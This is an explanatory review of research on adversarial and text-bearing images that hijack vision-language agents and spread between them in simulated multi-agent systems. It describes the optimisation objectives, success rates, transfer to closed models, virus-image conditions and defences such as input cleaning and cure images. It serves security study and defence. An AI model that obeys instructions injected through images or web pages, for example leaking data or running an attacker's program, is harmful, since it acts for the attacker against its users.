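# Immunity of vision-language multi-agent systems to adversarial images and injected content

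## What a team of vision-language agents is, and what immunity means for it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. An agent is a model that has a role, a memory and sometimes tools, such as web search or a mail account, and acts over many steps. Developers combine agents into a multi-agent system when a task needs more than one. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for these systems: robots and other embodied agents, virtual assistants, and software development. The agents cooperate by sending each other messages, which can include images when the agents run on VLMs.

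Exchanging pictures creates a security problem because an agent may keep a picture it receives and reuse it, so a picture altered to make one agent misbehave can spread to others. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in a simulation of up to a million agents. Researchers now describe the attack and its remedies in medical terms such as "virus", "infection", "cure", "vaccine" and "immunity". "Immunity" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a defence can provide one kind without the others.

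### The parts of an agent

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical agent into five modules. Perception takes in the surroundings, memory stores instructions and past interactions, a reasoning module (the language model itself) breaks the task into steps, tools connect the agent to outside software, and an action module turns the model's decisions into operations. The survey rates agents above plain language models on everything except security. Besides producing bad text, as a chatbot can, an agent that goes wrong can operate a machine or poison a database.

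Companies have begun to standardise how agents communicate. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 for linking agents to tools and data, and Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol in April 2025 for linking agents to each other. The main experiments on infectious images use a much simpler setup, in which agents chat in pairs over a series of rounds. In Gu and colleagues' design, an agent consists of a VLM, a chat history, an image album and a retrieval module. Wu and colleagues reuse this design, as does *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026).

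By default, every agent in the 2024 simulation runs the same VLM, an open model called LLaVA-1.5. The agents differ in their memories and their roles. Each role is a list of traits in the prompt: a name, a personality, a hobby and a favourite saying. The experimenters took these traits from data on the villagers in the video game *Animal Crossing*. Sharing one model saves computation, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the system easier to infect, presumably because a picture that works on one agent can work on the others too.

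The chat history holds recent questions and answers as text, and the album holds recent images. Both are fixed-length queues, so when one is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. The usual limits are three chat records and ten images.

Retrieval decides which image the agent takes out of its album. The module uses CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers (embeddings). CLIP's training places a picture close to a sentence that describes it. To pick an image, the module encodes a text query *P*, encodes every image *V* in the album *B*, and returns the image with the highest score:

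$$R(P,B)=\arg\max_{V\in B}\ \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{text}}(P)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Enc}_{\text{image}}(V)$$

Each embedding has length one, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the query and image embeddings, and a higher score means a closer match. There is no minimum score, so the highest-scoring of the ten images is chosen even if it matches the query poorly. The VLM has some training in refusing harmful requests, but it takes no part in the choice after writing the query.

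### One harmless exchange

Gu and colleagues print a complete sample chat between two of their agents. Arvene is a lion with a "big sister" personality and a taste for music, and Omarquy is a lazy deer who likes nature. At the start of each round, the simulation randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them. In this chat, Arvene asks and Omarquy answers.

Arvene's prompt contains the role, a chat history that is still empty, and the names of the ten pictures in the album, among them a grand piano, a claw-foot tub, an iron garden bench and a hanging terrarium. The model generates a plan from this text alone, which is to select the hanging terrarium. The retrieval module uses the plan as its query and returns the best-scoring picture. The model then receives that picture and generates a question asking what the plant in the hanging planter is. The question and the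 picture go to Omarquy, whose model receives them with its own role and history and answers that it is a small potted plant with green leaves.

Afterwards, both agents add the question and answer to their chat histories. Omarquy also adds the terrarium picture to its album, removing the oldest picture if the album is full. Arvene's album doesn't change, so both agents now have the picture. If the draw makes Omarquy a questioner in a later round, the picture can reach a third agent without further involvement from Arvene.

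An agent keeps an adversarial picture much longer than the record of the chat in which it arrived. Every agent has one chat per round, so with the usual settings a chat record lasts three rounds. An agent receives a picture only when it answers, which happens in about half the rounds, so a new picture in a full album of ten stays for about twenty rounds.

An attacker's image has to control several steps of this exchange. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered by optimisation so that a model gives an output the attacker chose. A virus image is an adversarial image that is also designed to spread. Ideally for the attacker, the virus image ranks first in retrieval whatever the plan says, and it makes the questioner ask a harmful question and the answerer give a harmful answer whatever their chat histories contain. Gu and colleagues state these conditions formally and note that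 real images meet them imperfectly. The chat history can help the attacker, because the model uses it to write the next plan. Wu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which harmful text in the history makes the virus image more likely to be retrieved, and retrieving it adds more harmful text to the history.

### Jailbreak and injection

Once such a picture reaches the model, it can cause two kinds of misbehaviour. A jailbreak makes the model produce what it was trained to refuse, while an injection makes it obey someone other than its user. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", insists that the two are different. By his definitions, which *The science and art of jailbreaking chatbots* quotes, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside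 the model. He does not count an attack as injection unless it mixes trusted and untrusted text.

Suppose Omarquy has a mail account and someone has altered the terrarium picture. If the picture makes Omarquy's model write instructions for a weapon, which it would refuse to give on request, that is a jailbreak. If the picture makes the model mail its owner's calendar to a stranger, that is an injection. The model's training doesn't forbid mailing a calendar, and the model would be right to do it if the owner asked, but here it followed the attacker's instruction. A picture that makes the model mail the weapon instructions to the stranger is both a jailbreak and an injection.

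*Agent Smith* targets both kinds of output. Gu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the 574 harmful strings in the AdvBench test set. The smaller version of the model gave an unacceptable response to only 28 of them, and the targets were drawn from the strings it normally handled safely. They also included function calls, which are pieces of structured text that trigger a tool. Better refusal training can help prevent an agent from writing weapon instructions, but it does very little to prevent unwanted calls to a tool such as a calendar.

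Injection is hard to remove because of how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists the current countermeasures: detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction, and marking for the model which part of its input is data. It argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not make one. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can persuade to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, later research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, similarly finds that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted text that a user supplies (reported in Willison,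 2026).

Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. A success rate for "prompt injection" can therefore cover different attacks in different publications.

### Four properties that go by the name of immunity

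The comparison between computer security and the immune system predates language models. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Forrest and colleagues, who modelled network intrusion detection on the way a body tells its own cells from foreign ones. The paper's own proposal is conceptual and extends the comparison to six layers, from trusted hardware at the bottom to "collective immunity" at the top, where agents share their defences. In this scheme, a vaccine is a defence against a known attack pattern. When it detects the pattern, it may let the input pass, block it, quarantine it or raise an alert. These responses affect the next agent in line quite differently, which is one reason to use narrower terms.

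Gu and colleagues distinguish carrying a virus image from showing symptoms. They model an outbreak with three probabilities: that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round (α), that a questioner carrying the image passes it to an answerer that lacks it (β), and that a carrier loses the image in a given round (γ). Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish pathogenicity, the power to cause harmful output, from contagiousness, the power to spread.

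*Resistance* means that an agent processes the virus image but responds as it would to an ordinary picture. A resistant agent has an α near zero.

*Blocked transmission*, which corresponds to a low β, means that the image does not pass from one agent to the next, either because the holder never retrieves it or because the receiver does not store it.

*Recovery* means that an infected agent returns to normal, which corresponds to a high γ. Researchers disagree about what counts as normal. Ma and colleagues call it "genuine recovery" only if the adversarial image is gone and the agent draws on its album as freely as before, and they call anything less suppression.

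*Protection of the population* means that an infection fails to take hold among the agents as a group even though only some of them have a defence. Nobody can observe this in a single agent. Wu and colleagues want it because a system may contain millions of agents on phones and vehicles, and the defender may be unable to change the code of most of them.

### Three cases that pull the properties apart

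If an agent stores a virus image but never retrieves it, transmission from that agent is blocked. Its resistance is unknown and somewhat doubtful, because in the pairwise design an image enters an agent's album when the agent answers a question about it, so the model has already seen the virus once and may have misbehaved then. Nor has the agent recovered in the sense of Ma and colleagues, since it behaves well only while some other image outscores the virus. If that image is a cure image (a harmless picture designed to be retrieved instead of the virus and to spread in the same way), the protection lasts, as Wu and colleagues say, only until the cure leaves the album. The oldest image drops out first, so a cure outlasts the virus only if it entered the album later. Otherwise the virus is left with no competitor.

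An agent can resist an adversarial image, refusing to produce the harmful output, and still be fully contagious. When it acts as the questioner, it retrieves the virus image, asks an innocent question about it and sends both to its partner. The partner stores the image regardless of what either agent says. Gu and colleagues accidentally produced this pattern in three of their failed attacks, where the image spread readily between agents but the carriers seldom produced the exact target text. Some of that apparent resistance came from strict scoring, since carriers often wrote something close to the target. But a well-behaved carrier is still dangerous in a mixed team, where the next agent may run on a weaker model.

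The usual statistics also omit a carrier that passes the image on without behaving harmfully. The current infection rate is the share of agents behaving harmfully in a given round, and the cumulative infection rate is the share that have done so at least once so far.

The last agent recovers but has no resistance, so it catches the infection again. This is normal in the equations of Gu and colleagues, where an agent that loses the image rejoins the uninfected and can receive it again at the next chat with a carrier. Wu and colleagues likewise give each cured agent some probability of becoming infected again. The population can still be protected despite repeated infection if agents lose the image fast enough relative to how fast they pass it on. The current infection rate can also fall below the cumulative rate, because recovered agents still count toward the cumulative rate. An agent infected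 five times counts only once in that rate.

Wu and colleagues use competing harmless images, which are intended to block transmission and so protect a whole population by defending a few agents. Vaccines aim to make agents resistant. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one kind, which plants memories of a safe refusal. Ma and colleagues propose self-diagnosis with deletion to help agents recover.

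## How an image can carry an attack into an agent

A malicious image has to work on one agent before it can spread through a team. The attacker can make small, optimised changes to its pixels, which a person sees as faint noise or doesn't notice at all. The attacker can also add words to the image for the model to read and obey. These two methods need different defences, because smoothing out noise leaves words legible, and a filter for suspicious words doesn't detect pixel changes.

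### Optimised pixels

A VLM first passes a picture through a vision encoder, which turns it into vectors that the language model processes together with the text. Suppose an attacker wants the terrarium picture from the earlier example to make Omarquy's model call a mail tool. The attacker writes out the text of that call, *z*, and searches for a change *δ* to the picture *x* that makes the model as likely as possible to produce it. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, write the search as

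$$\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon}\ \log \pi(z\mid x+\delta)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the text, and the condition under "max" means that no colour value in the picture may change by more than ε. They set ε to 16 steps on a scale of 256, a common limit for changes that people don't notice. The formula covers a single prompt, but an attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. Maximising the sum of the same quantity over many prompts gives a picture that usually works on other prompts too.

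Access to the model's parameters makes the search practical because it lets the attacker compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each colour value to make *z* more likely. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Without the parameters, the attacker sees only the model's answers and has to guess at hundreds of thousands of values. The gradient method suits images better than text because colour values can change by small amounts, while a text attack has to swap whole fragments of words.

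Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, measured how much an attacker must change an image for an attack to work. They attacked a 2023 version of LLaVA, so the figures are dated, but few later experiments vary the pixel limit so systematically. One attack made the model print a fixed sentence with a link to a malicious download. Another made it copy the user's words into a call to an email tool, and a third was a jailbreak. They tested the first two on 1,000 user instructions that they had not used in the optimisation, and the jailbreak on 100 harmful requests.

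| Largest change per colour value (out of 255) | Fixed sentence | Leaked conversation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Optimised text, no picture | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

The attack goes from useless to reliable as the limit rises from two steps to four. Causing the leak is harder than forcing the fixed sentence, presumably because the model has to reproduce a template exactly and fill it with whatever the user wrote. A fourth attack was meant to make the model behave as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, including in its answers to related questions such as which river runs beside it. This took much larger pixel changes than forcing specific output, with success rates of 5% at a limit of 8, 40% at 32 and 70% at 64.

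Often the attacker controls only part of what the model sees. Bailey and colleagues confined the changes to a square patch of the image. When the patch stayed in one place, a patch covering 7% of the image made the model output the predetermined sentence 95% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to work as often.

### From the model's text to the agent's actions

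Wu, Shah and colleagues tested whether such pictures could redirect a working web agent on a test classifieds site, forum and shop. In each of 200 tasks, the agent served one user while the attacker, posing as an ordinary seller or poster, controlled one image or one piece of text. The attacker might want the agent to add a certain product to the basket or report a wrong price. The altered image took up less than 5% of the page.

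Many web agents of the time used a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Anyone can download such a captioner, so the experimenters optimised the image against it instead of the closed main model. The attacker's text then appeared in 92% of captions. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o as the main model, and in 67% with the older GPT-4V. Developers had added the captioner to make the agent more capable, but it also exposed the agent to an attack that the main model's secrecy would otherwise have prevented.

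Against agents without an open captioner, the experimenters used several CLIP models as stand-ins, pushing the image's embedding towards the attacker's text in all of them at once. They expected the altered image to have a similar effect on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them carried the attacker's message and 19% of the attacks succeeded. When it was given only a screenshot of the page, 10% of the attacks succeeded. A separate synthetic test suggests why the rate was lower with screenshots. Success in that test ranged from 13%, for a small image surrounded by text that described the original, to 55%, for a large image with no such text.

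A second model that checks the agent's work gave some protection, but only when it read clean input. An evaluator that could reject the agent's actions and ask for another attempt lowered the success rate of the captioner attack from 31% to 25%. When the evaluator read the altered captions too, the rate rose to 36%. All these rates are conditional on exposure, since each run started on the page that held the altered item, and the experiments used only tasks that the best agent could already solve.

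An attacker has more to gain from an agent that operates a whole computer. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that control a Windows machine by taking screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and code. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a picture posted on social media. The patch was meant to make the model write a short program, which the agent's software would then run. A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a new screenshot. Patches optimised over twelve requests and twelve screenshots also worked on new ones. The model then wrote the complete program in 75% to 90% of samples at its normal level of randomness, and every time when it always chose the most likely next token.

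The patch also had to work in the middle of a task, after the agent had opened a browser and reached the post. Its success rate on new screens then fell to between 38% and 67%. Aichberger and colleagues point out that the patch would behave like a computer worm if the program made the agent like or share the post, though they did not build one.

The rates fall much further when experimenters check the computer afterwards. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed an optimised patch on web pages that an agent visited during a harmless task. It tested 600 cases, combining 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two pages, four harmless tasks and five open models. The model produced the target text in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted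 in 20.3%.

Success rates varied widely between models. The attack succeeded from end to end in 55.8% of cases on Qwen3.5-4B, against 14.2% on the larger Qwen3.5-9B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model made for operating screens, produced the target text every time, but no attack on it changed the computer as intended, because the model misclicked or repeated actions. A more skilled version could still be vulnerable. In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the attacker's chosen file and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for. All the harmless tasks required a terminal, so the malicious command was probably less of a detour than it would be in a shopping task, for example.

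### When an image works on a model it was not made for

In every experiment above except the CLIP attacks, the attacker had the parameters of the model or captioner that read the image. To attack a closed model, an attacker has to optimise the image against open models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. How well this works seems to depend on the image's purpose. Bailey and colleagues distinguish attacks that change the *data* in a picture, so that the model labels a panda as a dog, from attacks that hide *instructions* in it.

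Hidden instructions and jailbreaks have transferred poorly between models. Images that Bailey and colleagues made for LLaVA had no success on BLIP-2, and those made for BLIP-2 had none on LLaVA. An image optimised against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP succeeded 99.8% of the time on the first and 80.6% on the second, but failed on BLIP-2. Aichberger and colleagues optimised their patch for three Llama 3.2 models, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family.

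*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test, on more than 40 open models. Every jailbreak image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked one. Attacking eight models at once didn't help. Partial transfer appeared only between very similar models, such as those that started from identical components and differed in some of their training data. In these cases, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the attacked model also weakened the attack. The researchers did get strong transfer to most targets when they attacked eight models "highly similar" to the target, though they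 had no precise definition of similarity. They do not claim that transferable jailbreak images don't exist.

Later work has found some jailbreak images that transfer to closed models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images made on the open model Qwen-VL drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8% of cases on average. These are older models, and the rates vary widely with the set of harmful questions, from 11.4% to 58.7% for Gemini alone. This weakens the 2024 conclusion but doesn't overturn it, since the images work on closed models about a quarter of the time, while attackers who have a model's parameters succeed almost every time.

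Changing what a picture appears to show transfers better, plausibly because vision encoders trained on similar material learn to arrange pictures in similar ways. A change that moves a picture towards "dog" in several open encoders therefore has a fair chance of doing the same in a closed one. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by matching the altered picture to a target picture, both as a whole and part by part, across several encoders. It shows commercial models describing the target when asked what the picture contains. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered panda as a dog and an altered pizza as a scene with elephants. These chosen examples show that current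 models remain vulnerable, but not how often the attack works.

Models also differ in how well they resist adversarial images. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that direct transfer is weaker to commercial models than to open ones, and attributes this to the larger gap between commercial models and the models used to build the image. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which alters image and text together, finds the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. Among open models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks succeed about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every pixel limit, and more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger limits. The reason for Phi's resistance seems to be unknown.

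This suggests that an attacker who has never had access to the agents' VLM will find it much harder to make a virus image produce a chosen harmful output than to make it rank first in retrieval. The output depends on the VLM itself, while the ranking depends on CLIP, whose parameters are public, whatever model the agents run on.

### Words in the picture

An attacker can write an instruction in a picture without access to the model's parameters and without any optimisation. The words can be obvious, as in a pop-up or an advertisement, or easy to miss, as in fine print. On a web page, they can be in an element that the browser doesn't display but that an agent reading the page's source will find. These attacks exploit the lack of a firm line between instruction and data, the weakness the NCSC describes. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call it "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents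 security duality*.

Written instructions can be more effective than optimised pixels. When Wu, Shah and colleagues put the attacker's message in a product description and left every image unchanged, GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks. The best image attack on the same model succeeded in 31%, and it relied on the captioner to turn the image into text. However, people and text filters can find written attacks.

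Better reading ability can raise the risk because a model can't obey small print in a screenshot if it can't read it. Greater general competence can raise the risk too. Aichberger and colleagues found that attacks which only steer an agent towards a goal often fail because the compromised agent can't work out the malicious program for itself, so they encoded the whole program in the patch. A more capable agent would need less help. Wu, Shah and colleagues found that, across models and settings, agents that were better at their users' tasks also tended to carry out more of the attacker's tasks.

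The main exception in their data was GPT-4o, which was good at the tasks but much harder to hijack than GPT-4V. Their best guess was that OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source. A model has to be able to read an instruction before it can obey it, and training influences whether it then does. A new model can get better at both reading instructions and resisting malicious ones, so its risk has to be measured.

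The distinction between pixel attacks and written words is also less clear than it seems. When Bailey and colleagues optimised patches to work in any position, recognisable letters and objects appeared that nobody had deliberately added.

### How often injection works in 2026

The 20.3% in *AgentHijack* is a current figure for optimised pixels on screen-operating agents. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares written instructions inside images with text outside them. It tests a system that answers questions about photographs, with one agent coordinating six specialists. When the system used the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attacking the image alone, mainly with overlaid text, misled it on about 58% of the questions it normally got right. Misleading text outside the image did so on about 55%, and both together on 60.8%, so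 adding the image to the text attack gained little. Success here means a wrong answer, which is easier to cause than an unwanted action, and larger models such as GPT-4o did better.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested a text-only attack with and without safeguards. They hid an instruction in an invisible element of a web page and asked an agent to summarise the page, 50 times per condition. With no safeguard, the agent adopted the behaviour the attacker wanted in 90% of trials and a new identity in 98%. Telling it what not to do made no real difference (100% and 94%), and warning it to expect attacks lowered both rates to 64%. Combining prohibitions with a specific step for how to respond cut them to 4% and 0%. A strict definition of the agent's role prevented the behaviour change in every trial, but the agent still adopted the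 new identity in 36%. Because a few sentences in the system prompt could move the behaviour rate from 100% to 0%, an attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless the safeguards are reported with it.

The number of attempts matters as much. If each try succeeds 1% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries aren't independent, but more of them still raise the chance of success. In another text-only test by Qiao and colleagues, a prompt asking for a secret key failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. An attacker who posts an image where thousands of agents will see it gets many attempts with no extra effort.

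None of these three studies attacked a leading commercial agent of 2026 behind its developer's own filters. They tested open or older models with few added defenses, and a product with several layers of protection could resist such attacks far better.

### Cleaning the input

A pixel attack depends on exact pixel values, so a natural defence is to alter them before the image reaches the model. The agent's software can resize the image, compress it as a JPEG, or add random noise. It can also purify the image by having a generative model redraw it to remove the attacker's changes.

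Such steps do stop attacks that weren't built to survive them. The patch in *AgentHijack* produced the target text in 11 of 12 tests at its intended position on the page, but failed in all 96 tests at eight nearby positions. Liu and colleagues also attribute part of the drop in success between their offline and live tests to page rendering, cropping and compression. Randomly shifting or cropping each screenshot would probably have defeated this patch.

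Attackers can prepare for input cleaning. Aichberger and colleagues included resizing in the optimisation because their agents shrink every screenshot. Jia and colleagues vary brightness, contrast and colour balance while they build the image, so that it doesn't depend on any one rendering. The patches that Bailey and colleagues trained to work anywhere survived high levels of noise and JPEG compression without being trained against either, but they filled about half the picture. Input cleaning can therefore force an attacker to make larger and more conspicuous changes, which has some value if a person looks at the picture. The examples in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* went through the ordinary browser interfaces of three commercial services, so they survived whatever processing those services apply.

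Purification should work best against small, noise-like changes, which are all an attacker can make under a tight pixel limit. It is less useful against a patch made of letters and objects, because a model that redraws the picture will tend to keep them. Bailey and colleagues warn that, in earlier research on image classifiers, defences without a formal guarantee often looked strong because they obscured the gradient, then failed once an attacker worked around that. Progress on classifiers has also been slow. On one standard benchmark, the best accuracy under attack rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to only 70.69% in August 2023.

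Cleaning images also causes problems for honest users. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) tested its attack against five kinds of image processing, from geometric to pixel-level changes. The processing altered the model's original answers so much that one measure, whether the answer had changed at all, stayed at 100% and became useless. A defence strong enough to destroy the attack may also destroy detail that the agent needs, such as small text in a screenshot.

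Words in the picture survive all of this as long as they stay legible, so the software has to compare sources to catch them. Wu, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o caption each image separately and override any supplied text that disagreed. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero but required many extra model calls, as 70% of the pages in their tests held more than ten images. It also relies on GPT-4o's own captions, 38% of which the CLIP attack had already corrupted. Instructing the model to distrust inconsistent input had no effect, and paraphrasing the untrusted text only lowered the success rate from 31% to 27.5%. Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a separate module that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action and checks whether the action follows from the request.

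## How one image spread through a simulated population of agents

An adversarial image that controls one agent spreads only if that agent also picks it from its album and shows it to others. Gu and colleagues built images that do this, put them into simulated populations of 256 to about a million agents, and counted how many agents misbehaved in each round. Nearly all of them did within about 24 rounds. The experiment dates from 2024 and ran mainly on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so the infection rates are dated, but Wu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues still design their defences against the same mechanism.

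### What a virus image has to do

The attacker needs a single image that works on any pair of agents, whatever their roles and whatever they have discussed. Call the virus image *V\**. The questioner has an album *B*<sub>Q</sub> and a chat history *H*<sub>Q</sub>, the answerer has a history *H*<sub>A</sub>, and *M* is the VLM. Leaving out the role description and fixed instructions in each prompt, the conditions are:

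$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Retrieval:}\quad & R(P,B_Q)=V^{*}\ \text{ for every plan } P,\ \text{ if } V^{*}\in B_Q\\
\text{Question:}\quad & M(H_Q,V^{*})=Q_{\text{harm}}\ \text{ for every } H_Q\\
\text{Answer:}\quad & M(H_A,Q_{\text{harm}},V^{*})=A_{\text{harm}}\ \text{ for every } H_A
\end{aligned}$$

The image spreads when the retrieval condition holds, because the answerer stores whatever picture the questioner retrieves. The question and answer conditions cause the harmful behavior. If all three conditions held perfectly, every agent carrying the image would behave harmfully, and every questioner carrying it would infect its partner.

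Gu and colleagues built such an image by using the gradient method on a sum of three scores. One score rises as the image's embedding gets closer to the plans that agents write. The other two rise as the harmful text becomes more likely, one for the text as a question and the other for the text as an answer. Nobody can optimise over every possible plan and history, so they ran a clean system of 64 agents for 32 rounds and built the image from 512 of the 1,024 resulting chats.

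They used the remaining chats to check the result. For retrieval, they looked at the image's lowest score against any plan, because even an image with a high average isn't retrieved in a chat where an ordinary picture scores higher. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues observed that infected agents with different roles still made different plans, but those plans kept retrieving the same image.

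Two simplifications made the task easier. The harmful question and the harmful answer were the same text, so the image only had to force one output. The answer score also used the ordinary questions from the recorded chats instead of the harmful one, but the image still worked when the harmful question arrived.

The alteration took one of two forms. Some images had faint changes across the whole picture, limited to 8 or 16 steps out of 255 per colour value. Others had unlimited colour changes, but only within a frame 6 or 8 pixels wide, which covers about 7% or 9% of the 336-pixel-wide picture. Gu and colleagues intended both forms to escape human notice, though a frame of arbitrary colours is presumably easier to spot than faint noise.

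### One infection in two agents' memories

Wu and colleagues reran the attack and printed the memory of one agent, Mary, before and after the image reached it. Mary is a "peppy" mouse interested in fashion. Before the infection, its history contains two harmless chats, about a pink fountain and a bamboo plant, and its album contains ten pictures, including ones of a freezer, a barbell and a fire pit.

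The attacker has tampered with the album of one agent, Ronnie. In round 3, the draw makes Ronnie the questioner and Mary the answerer. Ronnie's model writes a plan, the retrieval module returns the virus image, and the model produces the harmful question. Mary's model receives the question with the image and produces the harmful answer. Both agents add the exchange to their chat histories, and the virus image replaces the oldest picture in Mary's album.

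In round 4, Mary is a questioner. The module always takes the image with the highest score, and the virus image scores only slightly higher than the picture Mary would otherwise have retrieved. Mary passes the virus image to its next partner, while Ronnie keeps its own copy. Mary stays infected until round 25, when another agent passes it a cure image from the defence that Wu and colleagues were testing.

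The attacker acted only once, by putting the picture in Ronnie's album. After that, the system ran as normal, drawing pairs of agents, retrieving a picture, asking about it and storing it. In a typical round, about half the carriers are questioners, and each can infect one partner, so the number of carriers can grow by about half per round until carriers start to meet each other.

Gu and colleagues compare this with an attacker who has to jailbreak agents one at a time. Even if every attempt works, jailbreaking one agent per round reaches only 32 agents after 32 rounds, an eighth of a population of 256. Agents also recover when the image drops out of their albums after about twenty rounds, so this attacker could keep only about twenty infected at once. The number of rounds needed for the infectious image to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population.

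### Results with 256 agents

The main experiment used the random pairs, three-record histories and ten-picture albums described earlier. It started with one infected album, and the agents had combinations of roles and pictures that had not been used to build the adversarial image. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes a source of variation that deployed systems normally have. Each result is an average over five harmful targets, and an agent counted as infected only when its output matched the target exactly.

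Gu and colleagues tested two styles of chat. In one, the instructions asked for a simple question about the picture, and the agents wrote short, similar sentences. In the other, the instructions told each agent to behave in character and explain its choice of picture. An agent described as a snooty mouse, for example, chose a cushion because it needed to unwind after being the centre of attention. The longer and more varied text made the attack harder. These are the results for the in-character chats:

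| Alteration | Current rate, round 8 | Current rate, round 16 | Current rate, round 24 | Cumulative rate, round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, 6 pixels | 9.5% | 81.5% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Frame, 8 pixels | 12.0% | 86.6% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Whole picture, limit 8 | 10.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Whole picture, limit 16 | 10.5% | 82.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

About one in ten agents was misbehaving at round 8 and more than eight in ten at round 16, so a defender who first notices the problem at round 8 has very little time to respond.

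In the short chats, all four alterations produced the same cumulative rates: 23.05% at round 8, 93.75% at round 16 and 99.61% (255 of 256 agents) at round 24. This is probably because nearly every transfer succeeded and the runs used the same sequence of random pairings, so the spread was limited only by which agents met. If so, the averages show little about how much the timing of an outbreak depends on chance in the first few rounds.

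In most of these runs, "harm" means that an agent repeats a fixed offensive sentence. Gu and colleagues also tried a function call as the target, and nearly all agents produced it before round 24. The function only printed a line of text, so the test shows that the agents would write the call, but not whether a working tool would have carried it out. The infection also made agents less useful. When Wu and colleagues gave agents ordinary requests during an outbreak and had GPT-4o score the replies, the scores fell sharply.

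### The million-agent run started with 1,024 infected albums

The paper's title says that a single image can jailbreak a million agents, and the caption of its opening figure says that the attacker feeds the image to one randomly chosen agent. But according to both the main text and the appendix, the experimenters started that run by putting the image into the albums of 1,024 agents, to save computation. The title is still accurate, because there was only one image, but the caption is wrong about how many agents were given it at the start.

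The difference matters because an attacker would have to get the image into 1,024 albums instead of one. The paper's largest run that started from one infected agent had 1,024 agents, so an outbreak that spreads from one agent to a million is an extrapolation.

Gu and colleagues ran populations of 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 agents, each with one agent in 1,024 infected at the start. At round 22, the current infection rates were 95.0%, 96.0% and 96.2%, so population size made almost no difference at the same starting share. Wu and colleagues varied the number of initial carriers from 1 to 16 in a much smaller population with their defence in place. More carriers made the outbreak start earlier but hardly changed its shape or peak.

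Starting from one agent would mostly slow the attack. If the number of carriers grows by half each round, going from one to 1,024 takes about 17 rounds, on top of the roughly 30 that the million-agent run needed to get close to 100%. The outbreak could also fail by chance if the image dropped out of the first carrier's album before that agent became a questioner. The album holds ten pictures, so the agent would have to answer for ten rounds in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

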